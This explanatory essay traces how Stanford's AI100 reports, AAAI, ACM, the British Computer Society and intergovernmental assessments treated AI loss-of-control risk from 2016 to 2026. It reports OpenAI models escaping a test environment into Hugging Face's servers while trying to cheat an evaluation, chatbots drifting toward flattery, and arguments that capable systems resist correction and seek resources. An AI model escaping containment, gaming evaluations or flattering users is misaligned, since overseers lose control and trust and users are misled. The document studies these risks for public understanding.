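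The same chapter includes a challenge called the AI Scientist, which is to build a system that by 2050 would do autonomous research worthy of a Nobel Prize and "make strategic choices about research goals". Hiroaki Kitano, a member of the panel, had proposed it in 2016. If such a system worked on AI itself, it would resemble the machine in I. J. Good's argument, which designs a better machine. The panel did not make this connection. The AI Scientist is also hard to reconcile with AI100's *Conclusions*, where the panel told AI researchers that "complete autonomy is not the eventual goal for AI systems."

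### General AI, a year after GPT-3

AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* answers a question that the 2016 report had settled in a few remarks. The panel defined general AI as systems with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. It judged that the best applications of the day were all still narrow, including AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The panel wrote that the method that produced AlphaGo was general, but the resulting player could only play Go.

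The panel described three lines of research that might lead to more general AI. One was self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to complete examples with a part missing, such as a sentence without its last word. Nobody has to label the examples, so the system can learn from vast amounts of data. The method worked especially well with the transformer, a type of neural network that can connect words far apart in a text.

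Researchers were also trying to build systems that learn many tasks without forgetting earlier ones. One approach trains a network on a variety of tasks so that it picks up general-purpose knowledge and then needs only a few examples to learn a new task.

The third line of research was reinforcement learning with broader rewards. AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning. Researchers had begun to reward systems for exploring unfamiliar situations or for discovering that a prediction was wrong, which encourages learning in any setting. Some systems also built a model of their surroundings and trained on scenarios simulated with it. The 2016 panel had based its reassurance partly on the absence of machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals". A system rewarded for novelty is far from having such goals, but this research was the most relevant to that criterion. The 2021 panel considered it only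 as a way to improve learning.

The panel thought AI systems lacked common sense, by which it meant a large store of mostly unconscious knowledge about the world, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to see abstract similarities between situations. The systems were "very far from human abilities" in all of these, and the panel thought they might never acquire them unless developers tied the systems more closely to the physical world. It gave no date and no argument for why a physical connection might be necessary. The panel was less sure in its chapter on open challenges, where it left open whether a system could learn good models of cause and effect from text alone.

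The panel wrote about language models roughly a year after OpenAI gave outside users access to GPT-3, a model trained on a vast body of text. It thought such models could produce news stories, poems and computer code that were often indistinguishable from human work. It also thought that they did not deeply understand what they processed, that this fundamentally limited their use in sensitive settings, and that the skill in using them was to find tasks where "their incomplete mastery still provides value".

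These were fair descriptions of GPT-3, but the panel's expectations are harder to reconcile with its evidence. It reported that performance kept improving along a regular curve as developers added data and made models larger. Yet it wrote that many researchers believed major advances would instead require a better ability to transfer learning to new tasks, and that this would probably mean combining statistical methods with symbolic reasoning (explicit rules and logic). In its summary for the twelfth question, it even suggested that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end." The panel listed real constraints, including limited data and computing power, but could not know how soon they would start to matter.

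The chapter also weakened an argument made by the study's leaders. Grosz and Stone had written in 2018 that general-purpose AI remained science fiction, mainly because different tasks required quite different algorithms. In 2021 the panel described the transformer, a single design that researchers were applying to text, images and protein structures, often with only a little retraining for each task. Stone now chaired the Standing Committee, whose members commented on the panel's drafts. The panel did not revisit the 2018 argument. It argued instead that general AI was distant because AI systems lacked common sense. Sceptics may be right to change their reasons as the evidence changes, but readers who had relied on the earlier reason should have been less confident by 2021.

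### "Terminator and robot overlord fears"

In its chapter on public sentiment, the panel wrote that public understanding of AI had become more nuanced since 2016 and was "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears". It said that for many people, those fears were giving way to concerns about discrimination, inequality, lost jobs, surveillance and disinformation.

The panel claimed here that many people were now less worried about a takeover than about social harms, and implied that they were right to be. It gave no survey evidence for the claim. It cited figures showing more talk about AI in the US Congress and more web searches for machine learning, which measure attention, not fear. It also cited a Pew survey and one by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who had replied to Etzioni, but only to show which groups felt positive about AI. By calling the change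 "more nuanced", the panel treated the fears as a misunderstanding that people outgrow. That description fits fears of film robots, but the panel did not separate these from the argument about badly stated goals, which it had taken seriously enough to mention in its chapter on dangers.

The panel objected to stories of a "battle for dominance with humans" because it thought they hide the people who build and direct AI and encourage a false belief that technology shapes society "in a manner that humans are helpless to control, alter or steer." It wrote that a minority still promoted this kind of inevitability, citing in a footnote a Telegraph article about Elon Musk's quest to stop an AI apocalypse.

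This is a good argument against fatalism, but Bostrom and Russell were not fatalists. They asked for research because they thought that human choices, made early enough, would decide the outcome. When the panel mentioned "losing meaningful control", it also assumed that people have control now and might have less later, so the fact that humans are in charge today does not show that they will stay in charge.

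### 2016 and 2021 compared

| | 2016 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on threat | "No cause for concern" about an imminent threat | None in the chapters on dangers and general AI or in the conclusions |
| Time horizon | Up to 2030 | Near term for dangers; no date for general AI |
| Dangers named | Public alarm, ill-informed regulation, unjustified surveillance, manipulation, learned discrimination, unequal benefits | Techno-solutionism, misuse of statistics in justice, disinformation, discrimination and error in medicine; a sentence on losing control |
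| Tone | Worried that fear would hold AI back | "Urgent to think seriously about the downsides" |

The two panels named some of the same dangers, such as discrimination and manipulation, and the 2021 panel noted that mistrust and over-reliance in medicine had been a central concern of its predecessor. They differed more in the weight they gave these dangers. The 2016 panel treated them as secondary to the risk that a frightened public would slow AI down. The 2021 panel credited the press with raising awareness of "legitimate concerns", though it still accused the media of exaggerating in both directions. It also criticised AI researchers for not engaging enough with the public.

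The 2021 panel was also more open to government regulation than the 2016 panel, which had called attempts to regulate AI as a whole misguided. The 2021 panel considered it too early for a policy across all industries, but it wanted governments to invest more in regulation. It counted at least 117 documents on AI principles from 2015 to 2020, most of them from companies, and judged such statements to be of limited use unless governments could enforce and oversee them.

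The 2021 report is harder to test than the first because its time horizon is vaguer. Readers can check the first panel's predictions in 2030. The second panel's view that AI might never gain common sense without a closer connection to the physical world has no deadline, and refuting it would require an agreed definition of common sense.

### Reassurance dropped, or subject changed?

The panel may have left out a verdict because it no longer believed the 2016 reassurance, or because it had turned its attention to present harms and saw no need to repeat it.

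The first reading is supported by the panel's calling loss of control "more concerning", citing work by people who took it seriously, and making alignment a central aim of the field. The report's conclusions support that reading less than they seem to. The panel wrote there that AI had reached an "inflection point" and that it was now urgent to consider the risks, but its examples were deepfakes, unaccountable algorithms and bias, all of which already existed.

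The panel's description of its scope favours the second reading. In the chapter on opportunities, it said that it was describing near-term benefits and that the dangers chapter covered "the same time frame". The panel therefore gave no verdict on the distant future because it thought it was answering a question about the near term.

The launch announcement also implied that a superintelligent takeover was not a real danger. According to Brown University, the panel did not envision "a dystopian scenario in which super-intelligent machines take over the world", and the "real" dangers were "a bit more subtle". Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has the same wording and credits it to a Brown employee. In the report itself, the panel had instead called its four dangers "subtler" than machines that spy and kill.

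A press office's sentence is weaker evidence than the panel's own text. "Does not envision" is also ambiguous, since the panel could have considered the scenario and rejected it, or never discussed it. But Littman, Stone and Horvitz all supplied quotations for the announcement, so they may well have known how it presented the panel's view. Horvitz had put loss of control on the study's list of topics in 2014, but he did not mention it when he praised the report's "assessment of the frontiers of our current understandings".

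Littman explained his aim a few months later in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*. He imagined the whole series on a shelf one day and wanted his volume to be a time capsule of "what is on people's minds right now". He said the panel had disagreed less than he expected, and he described disagreements over military AI and whether machines could replace human caregivers. If the members had argued seriously about superintelligence, he would probably have mentioned it, but one newspaper article isn't enough to be sure.

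In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2022) summarised the report for other researchers. It said the report had concluded that AI had moved from the laboratory into people's lives, which made it more urgent to understand AI's negative effects, but it did not mention control.

Early readers do not seem to have noticed a retreat either. GeekWire listed the risks as deepfakes, manipulative bots, bias and invasions of privacy. Etzioni had co-written the 2016 report and complained of fearmongering at the time. ActuIA reported that he was pleased the new report avoided sensationalism.

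The second reading therefore fits better, with one qualification. The panel had changed the subject, and those who presented its work still considered a machine takeover far-fetched, but its members no longer treated loss of control as a fantasy of the popular press. The report mentioned it in one sentence, cited a respectable source, and did not assess how likely it was.

Littman came closer to the long-term worry when he talked to the Brown newspaper about recommendation systems. He said researchers had built them with largely good intentions, but they had become "a little bit monstrous", and it was "really hard to put the genie back in the bottle". He was describing a gradual loss of control without superintelligence. He hoped the 2026 panel could report progress on "making AI more cognizant about the world that it lives in" and about its own effects. Such a system would make fewer mistakes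 like Optum's, but if its goals were still slightly wrong, it would also be better able to notice that its operators were about to correct it.

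## AAAI, ACM and the British Computer Society after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next eight months, ACM, the British Computer Society and 19 presidents of AAAI published views on the dangers of AI. Hundreds of researchers also signed two much stronger warnings, which no society adopted. Some people signed both the mild texts and the strong ones.

### Nineteen AAAI presidents

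On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories include Stuart Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Bart Selman, a past president of AAAI.

AAAI's leaders published their own letter, "Working together on our future with AI", in April. The signatories were the president, Francesca Rossi; the president-elect, Stephen Smith; and 17 former presidents, including Selman. At least six of the 19 had sat on the 2008–09 panel.

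AAAI's presidents wanted to offer "a balanced perspective". They praised the use of AI in cancer screening and protein structure research, then listed their concerns: errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors, and effects on jobs. They asked governments to fund research on large models, encourage risk assessment and "insightfully regulate applications". They asked companies to give university researchers access to their models and to share their safety work.

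The presidents came closest to discussing long-term risk when they encouraged AAAI's members to do more on safety and to study "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI". They did not mention AGI, superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and they took no view on a pause.

It is surprising that Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz signed the 2023 letter, which left out loss of control. In 2015 they had written that computer scientists must keep investigating the subject even if they thought the risk very small, and by 2023 AI systems were far more capable. The most likely explanation is that the letter could contain only what all 19 signatories accepted. Selman wanted laboratories to stop training larger models, while Subbarao Kambhampati, another signatory, has long argued that language models cannot plan on their own, but both could agree to a letter about bias and privacy.

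The presidents also spoke only for themselves. A note under their names distinguishes their views from those of their institutions, and nothing in the letter indicates a vote by AAAI.

### One sentence on extinction

At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. The reporter Kevin Roose quoted it as beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and said it puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

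The signatories included several people who had shaped the earlier official texts, among them Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Yi Zeng, who had led the drafting of the Beijing principles. Horvitz also signed, only weeks after signing the AAAI presidents' letter, so the fact that the letter did not mention extinction does not show what he thought about it. Dario Amodei, whose paper on safety problems the White House had quoted in 2016, signed as chief executive of Anthropic.

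The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* listed three winners of the Turing Award, ACM's highest honour, among the signatories: Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Bengio and Hinton shared their award with Yann LeCun of Meta, who did not sign, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Meta's leaders did not sign either. A couple of weeks later, LeCun told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous".

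LeCun had signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, but their words on existential risk had not committed him to ranking AI with nuclear war.

The statement commits its signatories to much more than the 2015 open letter did, because nobody who thought the danger was imaginary could sign it. But it gives no probability, date or mechanism. A signatory might think the chance of extinction was 1% and still want governments to treat it as a priority, as they do with pandemics. None of the professional societies adopted the statement.

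### ACM's principles

ACM's Technology Policy Council, which speaks for the society on policy, published principles for generative AI in June 2023. It warned that these systems could do significant or even catastrophic harm, and that existing ways of preventing it would probably not be enough. ACM had not used language that strong in its 2017 statement on algorithms or its 2018 code.

The principles themselves are more ordinary. Four of them (transparency; auditing and the right to contest decisions; limits on environmental damage; and security and privacy) came from a statement on algorithms that ACM's American and European committees had issued the year before. Of the four new ones, one covered intellectual property, another covered people's control of their personal data, and a third called for legal limits on deployment, so that no high-risk system would operate without adequate safeguards,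 including a human in the loop.

Under ACM's last new principle, "correctability", companies should keep a public record where people can report a system's mistakes and, if they wish, add corrections. A chatbot that invents a court case can be correctable in this sense. This is much simpler than the similarly named corrigibility that IEEE's committee had asked for in 2016, which concerns systems that might try to stop their operators from changing them. ACM's council did not discuss that problem.

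The council therefore named catastrophic harm without describing how it might happen, and its remedies suit harms that people can see and report. A human in the loop helps only if that person understands what the system is doing in time to stop it. Dietterich and Horvitz had raised this problem about autopilots.

### The British Computer Society's denial

The British Computer Society, a chartered professional body for computing, responded to warnings about AI in July 2023 with an open letter to the British government and industry, signed by more than 1,300 people. The signatories said that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a transformative force for good if people made the right decisions about developing and using it. They wanted Britain to lead in professional and technical standards for AI, backed by a code of conduct, international cooperation and properly funded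 regulation.

The letter went further than the 2016 Stanford panel, which had offered reassurance only about an "imminent" threat. The letter set no time limit and gave no technical reason. The society's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, told the BBC that the letter showed Britain's technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". Very few signatories of the May statement believed in that scenario either, since the argument in Bostrom's book concerns systems that are indifferent to people.

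The "if" in the letter also weakens its denial. If a good outcome depends on the right decisions, wrong decisions could lead to a bad outcome, and the signatories did not explain why that outcome could never be extinction. Russell also thinks that AI will be enormously beneficial if people get the design right. He and the British signatories disagree about how bad failure could be, and the letter does not help a reader decide who is right.

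The standards, code of conduct and funded regulators that the society wanted would be useful whether or not the risk of extinction is real, and are what one would expect from a body whose business is professional standards. The signatures are good evidence that many people in British computing disliked the public alarm, but most of the signatories were not AI researchers, and 1,300 is a small fraction of the society's membership.

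### AAAI's panel of 2025

AAAI returned to the subject with a Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, which reported in March 2025. Rossi's panel met mostly online from the summer of 2024, with one full day together in January 2025, and covered 17 topics. Its members included Oren Etzioni, who polled AAAI's fellows in 2016, and Russell, who had publicly objected to Etzioni's conclusions. Rodney Brooks and Peter Stone had served on the first Stanford panel, and Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich on the 2008–09 panel. Bengio and Peter Norvig, the co-author of Russell's textbook, contributed to the chapter on AGI.

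AAAI gave the chapter on ethics and safety to Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. In one paragraph, they made the argument that the 2009 report had omitted, which runs from badly stated objectives to machines that people cannot stop. They began with Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should "expect the machines to take control", and they called self-preservation and acquiring resources "logical necessities for pursuing almost any objective".

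That last claim is stronger than the "often" that Russell and his co-authors used in 2015, and the earlier wording is better because a thermostat pursues an objective without protecting itself or acquiring anything. The argument also needs the premise that the system is capable enough to plan and that its objective rewards further effort.

Conitzer and Russell also explained why the field had said so little. AI had gone through several "winters", when funding and reputation collapsed after researchers promised too much. Many people who worked on machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". They wrote that the community learned not to speculate about the future, and that philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead.

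If this explanation is right, much of the societies' silence had little to do with the strength of the argument. The explanation fits ACM's texts and the AAAI presidents' letter fairly well. It fits the reassurances less well, because a panel that advises the public about the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes is also speculating about the future. Researchers seem to have applied the rule against speculation more strictly to alarming forecasts than to comforting ones.

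The two chairs thought that some ideas once seen as futurism had become ordinary engineering. Developers now steer leading models partly with principles in plain English, such as a preference for the answer a peaceful and wise person would give. Five years earlier, the chairs wrote, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea. But they called current alignment methods "extremely brittle" and doubted whether any of them was the right approach. They also asked what the early warning signs of AI systems "escaping human control" might be, and what would count as failsafe AI.

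They also objected to the division between people who study present harms, such as discrimination, and those who study future ones. Some researchers suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem important and to distract from the harm they already do. Conitzer and Russell doubted that companies benefit from saying their technology could end humanity, though they conceded that a sense of inevitability could discourage people from responding.

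The chapter discusses the long-term worry at greater length and more seriously than any earlier AAAI panel had. But Rossi chose one of the best-known advocates of that worry to write it, and Etzioni or Brooks might have written a quite different chapter. A note in the report describes the findings as the opinions of the panel members.

### The survey

The panel also surveyed the AAAI community and received 475 replies. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

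In the most quoted result, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches, by giving models more data and computing power, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. In a choice of research goals, 77% preferred AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough to reach AGI.

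The TechSpot writer zohaibahd reported in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* that 82% of respondents wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies developed it, and that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place.

These figures probably represent fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. Nearly all of AAAI's percentages for ethics and safety exactly match whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that only about a third of respondents answered that part. People who care about AGI, whether they are for or against it, were presumably more likely to answer the questions on it.

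The 70% who opposed a halt is also weak evidence that respondents were unworried. RTInsights explained that this majority included people who thought a halt would be impossible to enforce. A researcher who fears AGI but expects a ban to push the work into less careful hands would also oppose one. The 82% who favoured taking AGI out of private ownership suggests concern, since people who thought AGI harmless would have less reason to want this, though some may simply have wanted to share the profits.

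The answer on scaling is about a method and doesn't include a date. A respondent could expect AGI within five years and still tick "very unlikely" if they thought it needed one more idea. It is also unclear what counts as the current approach. By early 2025 OpenAI was improving its models by letting them spend longer on each answer, which the TechSpot article describes as an alternative to scaling and others would call a continuation of it. If AGI arrived that way, people could disagree about whether the 76% had been wrong.

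The 2025 survey can't show whether opinion had moved since Etzioni's 2016 poll. Etzioni polled only elected fellows and asked them when superintelligence would come. The 2025 survey included students, and it included a question on whether one method would lead to AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. Neither measured how worried people were.

### Two surveys that did ask about worry

Two larger surveys of AI researchers did include the question, and their results seem to conflict. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

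For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% gave answers about alignment and control. One respondent did not fear "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but worried about how people would use much stupider systems. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that the safety debate gives too much attention to speculative risks.

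Their criticism of the 2023 survey is partly fair. They pointed out that an organisation focused on existential risk had run it, and that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could foresee the future. Someone who has never thought about extinction may write 10% to avoid writing zero. But asking for a person's single greatest worry does not measure how many people have a smaller one, and the answers were widely spread, with only 10.6% naming the most common worry, malicious use. People may also name what they see around them, such as fake news, before something they think has a one-in-ten chance of happening decades later.

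Even so, anyone who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance of extinction ought to worry about it more than most other things. Few researchers put it first, which suggests that many of the probabilities given in the 2023 survey were not firmly held.

| Survey | Who replied | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI fellows, 2016 | 80 of 193 fellows | When will superintelligence arrive? | 92.5% said in more than 25 years, or never |
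| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | How likely are outcomes as bad as extinction? | 38–51% gave at least a 10% chance |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | What one thing worries you most? | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
| AAAI, 2025 | At most 475, who chose their topics | Will scaling current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
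| AAAI, 2025 | At most 475, who chose their topics | Should AGI research halt until people can fully control it? | 70% opposed |

### Since the panel

In December 2025, members of AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research began a series of video discussions of their report, starting with AGI (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos took part, and Rossi moderated.

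IEEE continued to work through standards, and in 2024 it published one on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, which it had listed as a project in 2019. A fail-safe mechanism brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, as a train's brakes do when the driver lets go of the handle. Engineers have traditionally used such mechanisms to deal with loss of control, and they work on machines that do not act to circumvent them.

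AAAI, ACM, IEEE and the British Computer Society have made no known statement on the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside organisations' systems without permission, though a committee may have commented unnoticed. ACM's rule on deployment did not apply because the agents were still being tested. The most relevant official text is IEEE's 2016 draft, which calls for secure test environments.

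## The 2026 Stanford report and the intergovernmental assessments

The professional societies made no known statement on the 2026 incidents, but a Stanford panel discussed one of them in *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report of the One Hundred Year Study (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. The panel described how OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers, and concluded that AI risks once seen as "pure science fiction" were now emerging. By then governments had commissioned their own expert assessments, which appear more often than the Stanford reports.

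### A smaller panel and the same questions

Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, now chairs AI100's Standing Committee, which commissioned the report. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, led the panel of 12, which had five fewer members than either earlier panel. The members include Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*), as well as three researchers who work in Germany, Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan (University of Bonn, 2026, *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat*).

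Of these seven, only Walsh appears in the list of the previous panel's members in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (Smith, 2021). Norvig had contributed to the chapter on AGI in AAAI's 2025 report. Wooldridge is best known for research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs cooperate or compete, and has not been prominent in warning about superintelligence. AAAI's 2025 chapter on safety was easier to discount because its co-author Stuart Russell had been making the argument for a decade.

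The panel answered the twelve standing questions that the committee had written for the 2021 edition, including the one on AI's "most pressing" dangers. Because the questions were the same, readers can compare the 2021 and 2026 answers more fairly than they can compare either with the 2016 report, which had a different charge.

### "Once seen as pure science fiction"

The news site AIhub published the panel's twelve main conclusions in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The panel's tenth conclusion was that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that existing ethical concerns needed increasing attention.

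The panel did not say who had once seen the risks that way, but several of the study's leaders had. Eric Horvitz, its founder, wrote with Thomas Dietterich in January 2015 that doomsday scenarios were more science fiction than fact. The 2016 panel dismissed "fantastic predictions", and two years later Grosz and Stone called general-purpose AI science fiction. The tenth conclusion therefore partly corrects earlier statements by the study and its leaders.

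The panel also did not specify in that sentence which risks it meant, and "emerging" could describe anything from a first warning sign to a serious danger. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) paraphrased the panel as believing these risks were already happening, which is stronger than the English wording.

None of the twelve conclusions contains the terms "loss of control", "existential risk", "extinction", "superintelligence" or "AGI". The summaries in the 2021 report also left out that panel's one sentence on losing control. Someone who reads only the main points of either edition will not learn that researchers worry about systems that resist correction.

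The sixth conclusion comes closest. The panel called cybersecurity a major area of risk for the abuse of AI and also "a possible area in which powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". The second phrase is about harm from the systems themselves rather than from people who misuse them. This is a real change from 2016, when the panel thought near-term systems were unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people". But "possible" and "might" are oddly cautious for something that had already happened in July, unless the panel had much larger harms in mind.

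### The events behind the conclusion

Infobae describes three developments that the panel cited, and they support the tenth conclusion to different degrees.

The break-in is the most relevant. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left their isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and according to Infobae they were trying to cheat on an evaluation. This resembles the first half of Nick Bostrom's argument, in which a system pursues a badly stated goal in a way its designers did not intend.

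The panel pointed out that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. That is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a product with its safeguards on. The explanation is less reassuring about testing, because the isolated environment was also a safeguard, and it failed. In 2016, IEEE's committee on superintelligence asked for secure test environments but wanted teams to treat such "boxing" only as a backup.

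The panel's second example was Anthropic's decision in April to hold back the public release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Those findings show how capable AI systems had become, and a system that can find such flaws is better equipped to escape a test environment. But Anthropic stayed in control of the model and noticed the danger in time.

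The third development was in warfare. The panel wrote that in active conflicts, AI systems had already made decisions to attack with lethal weapons without human intervention, and it called for new rules of combat to prevent humanitarian disasters. However, an army that uses such systems has given up some control on purpose, as with the weapons the 2021 panel discussed.

Only the break-in involved AI systems acting against the wishes of the people who ran them. It was much smaller than the scenario in Bostrom's book, and OpenAI could still shut the models down afterwards.

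### Harms to users and the public

Much of the report is about harms that don't depend on AI systems acting on their own. The 2021 panel had given little evidence for its warning about disinformation, but the 2026 panel had more. It wrote that fake images, voices and videos had ended a century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence. Sexual images made without the subject's consent increased by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025.

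The FBI put American losses from internet fraud and other online crime at almost $21 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The panel attributed much of the increase to AI. The whole increase was a little over $4 billion, about a fifth of the 2025 total.

The panel cited two experiments that also bear on how hard it is to state a goal. In the first, published in *Science* in 2026, people who talked to a chatbot designed to agree with them became less willing to resolve their conflicts and more certain that they were right. They also preferred its answers. Training a chatbot to give answers people like will therefore tend to make it flatter them, even if the developer wanted it to give good advice.

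In the second study, published in *Nature* in 2025, people could hand a task to an AI system and give it only a general goal, such as earning more money. The proportion who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12%. Dietterich and Horvitz proposed in 2015 that AI systems should work out what people mean. That helps when an instruction is accidentally vague, but much less when the person prefers not to spell out what they want.

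The evidence on jobs was mixed. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that by June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. A 2026 study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in such jobs but no rise in unemployment, and researchers found no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark.

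The three panels also viewed the public differently. The first feared that alarmed citizens would hold AI back, and the second thought many people were outgrowing their fears of robot overlords. The third complained that AI was affecting billions of people who had had "little say" in how companies developed it. It cited a Pew Research Center finding that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

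Infobae reports that the panel wanted people to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision rather than a destiny. The 2021 panel had similarly objected to stories in which humans are helpless to steer the technology. The new panel added an experiment in which people who were told that AI replaces jobs took less part in politics. Such fatalism would make any danger from AI, near or distant, harder to manage.

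### Scaling and a missed forecast

The panel credited scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but wrote that scaling was running into limits. Good new training data had become scarce and computing prohibitively expensive. According to Infobae, developing a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021, and training one cost close to $500 million in 2026. Another hundredfold increase would bring the cost of a single model to $50 billion.

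The panel expected the next advances to come from more efficient algorithms, smaller models, and systems that reason for longer before they answer. The computing power a system uses to produce answers, rather than to train, is called inference-time compute.

The 2026 report also admitted that the 2021 report had not foreseen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 14 months later. The 2021 panel had seen that language models kept improving as developers made them larger, but it misjudged how far the existing method would go and suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be ending.

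The 2026 panel also expected the method of the day to reach its limits. Its forecast is better supported, because the panel named specific shortages and a hundredfold rise in cost, and did not expect progress to stop. Still, the failure of the earlier prediction is a reason to be careful with this one. The panel seems to have agreed, writing in a line Constantin quotes, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

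A limit to scaling would matter for long-term risk mainly if it slowed AI down and gave researchers more time to learn how to control very capable systems. The panel did not predict a slowdown. It wrote in its last conclusion that few people had foreseen where AI would be by 2026, and that if the pace continued, the next five years should "surprise us just as much". The shift towards reasoning also makes a system's abilities harder to judge in advance, because its developer can get more out of the same model by letting it run longer.

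A shortage of money could also slow progress. The panel called the investment in data centres and chips unprecedented and noted fears of a financial bubble. It could not find the benefits of AI in economic statistics or companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". Infobae noticed that another chapter treats American productivity in 2025 as an early sign of those benefits, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

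Wooldridge said in a statement that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. Grosz and Stone had thought general-purpose AI was remote because they expected each task to need its own algorithm, and by 2026 that expectation had clearly proved wrong. But a tool that people use for many purposes may do some of them badly, so it is not necessarily AGI. Researchers still had no consensus on what would count as AGI or how close it was.

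### The three editions side by side

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and size of panel | Peter Stone; 17 | Michael Littman; 17 | Michael Wooldridge; 12 |
| Danger from AI itself | "No cause for concern" about an imminent threat | Losing control becomes "more concerning" as AI grows more capable | Risks once seen as science fiction "now emerging" |
| Other dangers | Public alarm, ill-informed regulation, surveillance, discrimination | Techno-solutionism, misuse of statistics in justice, disinformation, errors in medicine | Cyberattacks, fake images and recordings, power in few hands, strain on energy and water |
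| General AI | None exists; superhuman robots "probably" not even possible | Systems "very far from human abilities" in common sense | General-purpose tools in everyday use |
| Source of progress | Small steps in specialised systems | Larger models, but major advances probably need new methods | Scaling until now; reasoning and better algorithms next |
| Military AI | Out of scope | Fears about autonomous weapons | In use in active conflicts |
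| The public | Its fear could slow AI down | Moving beyond "robot overlord fears" | Has had little say |

The 2026 report answered the same standing questions as the 2021 report but gave cyberattacks their own conclusion. The 2021 panel had discussed four dangers under separate headings, and cyberattacks were not one of them. This is the clearest sign that events, not just new authors, changed the panel's view.

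### The International AI Safety Report

In 2016 the White House relied on workshops and a call for public comments. Ten years later governments had more direct sources of advice.

The first of the intergovernmental assessments, the International AI Safety Report, came out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio became its chair. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second, which more than 100 experts worked on, appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India whose discussions it was meant to inform. The report summarises evidence and leaves policy recommendations to governments.

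The International AI Safety Report discusses loss of control by name, unlike the main conclusions of Stanford's 2026 report. The 2025 edition defined it as hypothetical future scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that the systems of the day were not capable of this, but sharp disagreement among experts about the next several years. Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it only modestly likely but harmful enough to deserve attention.

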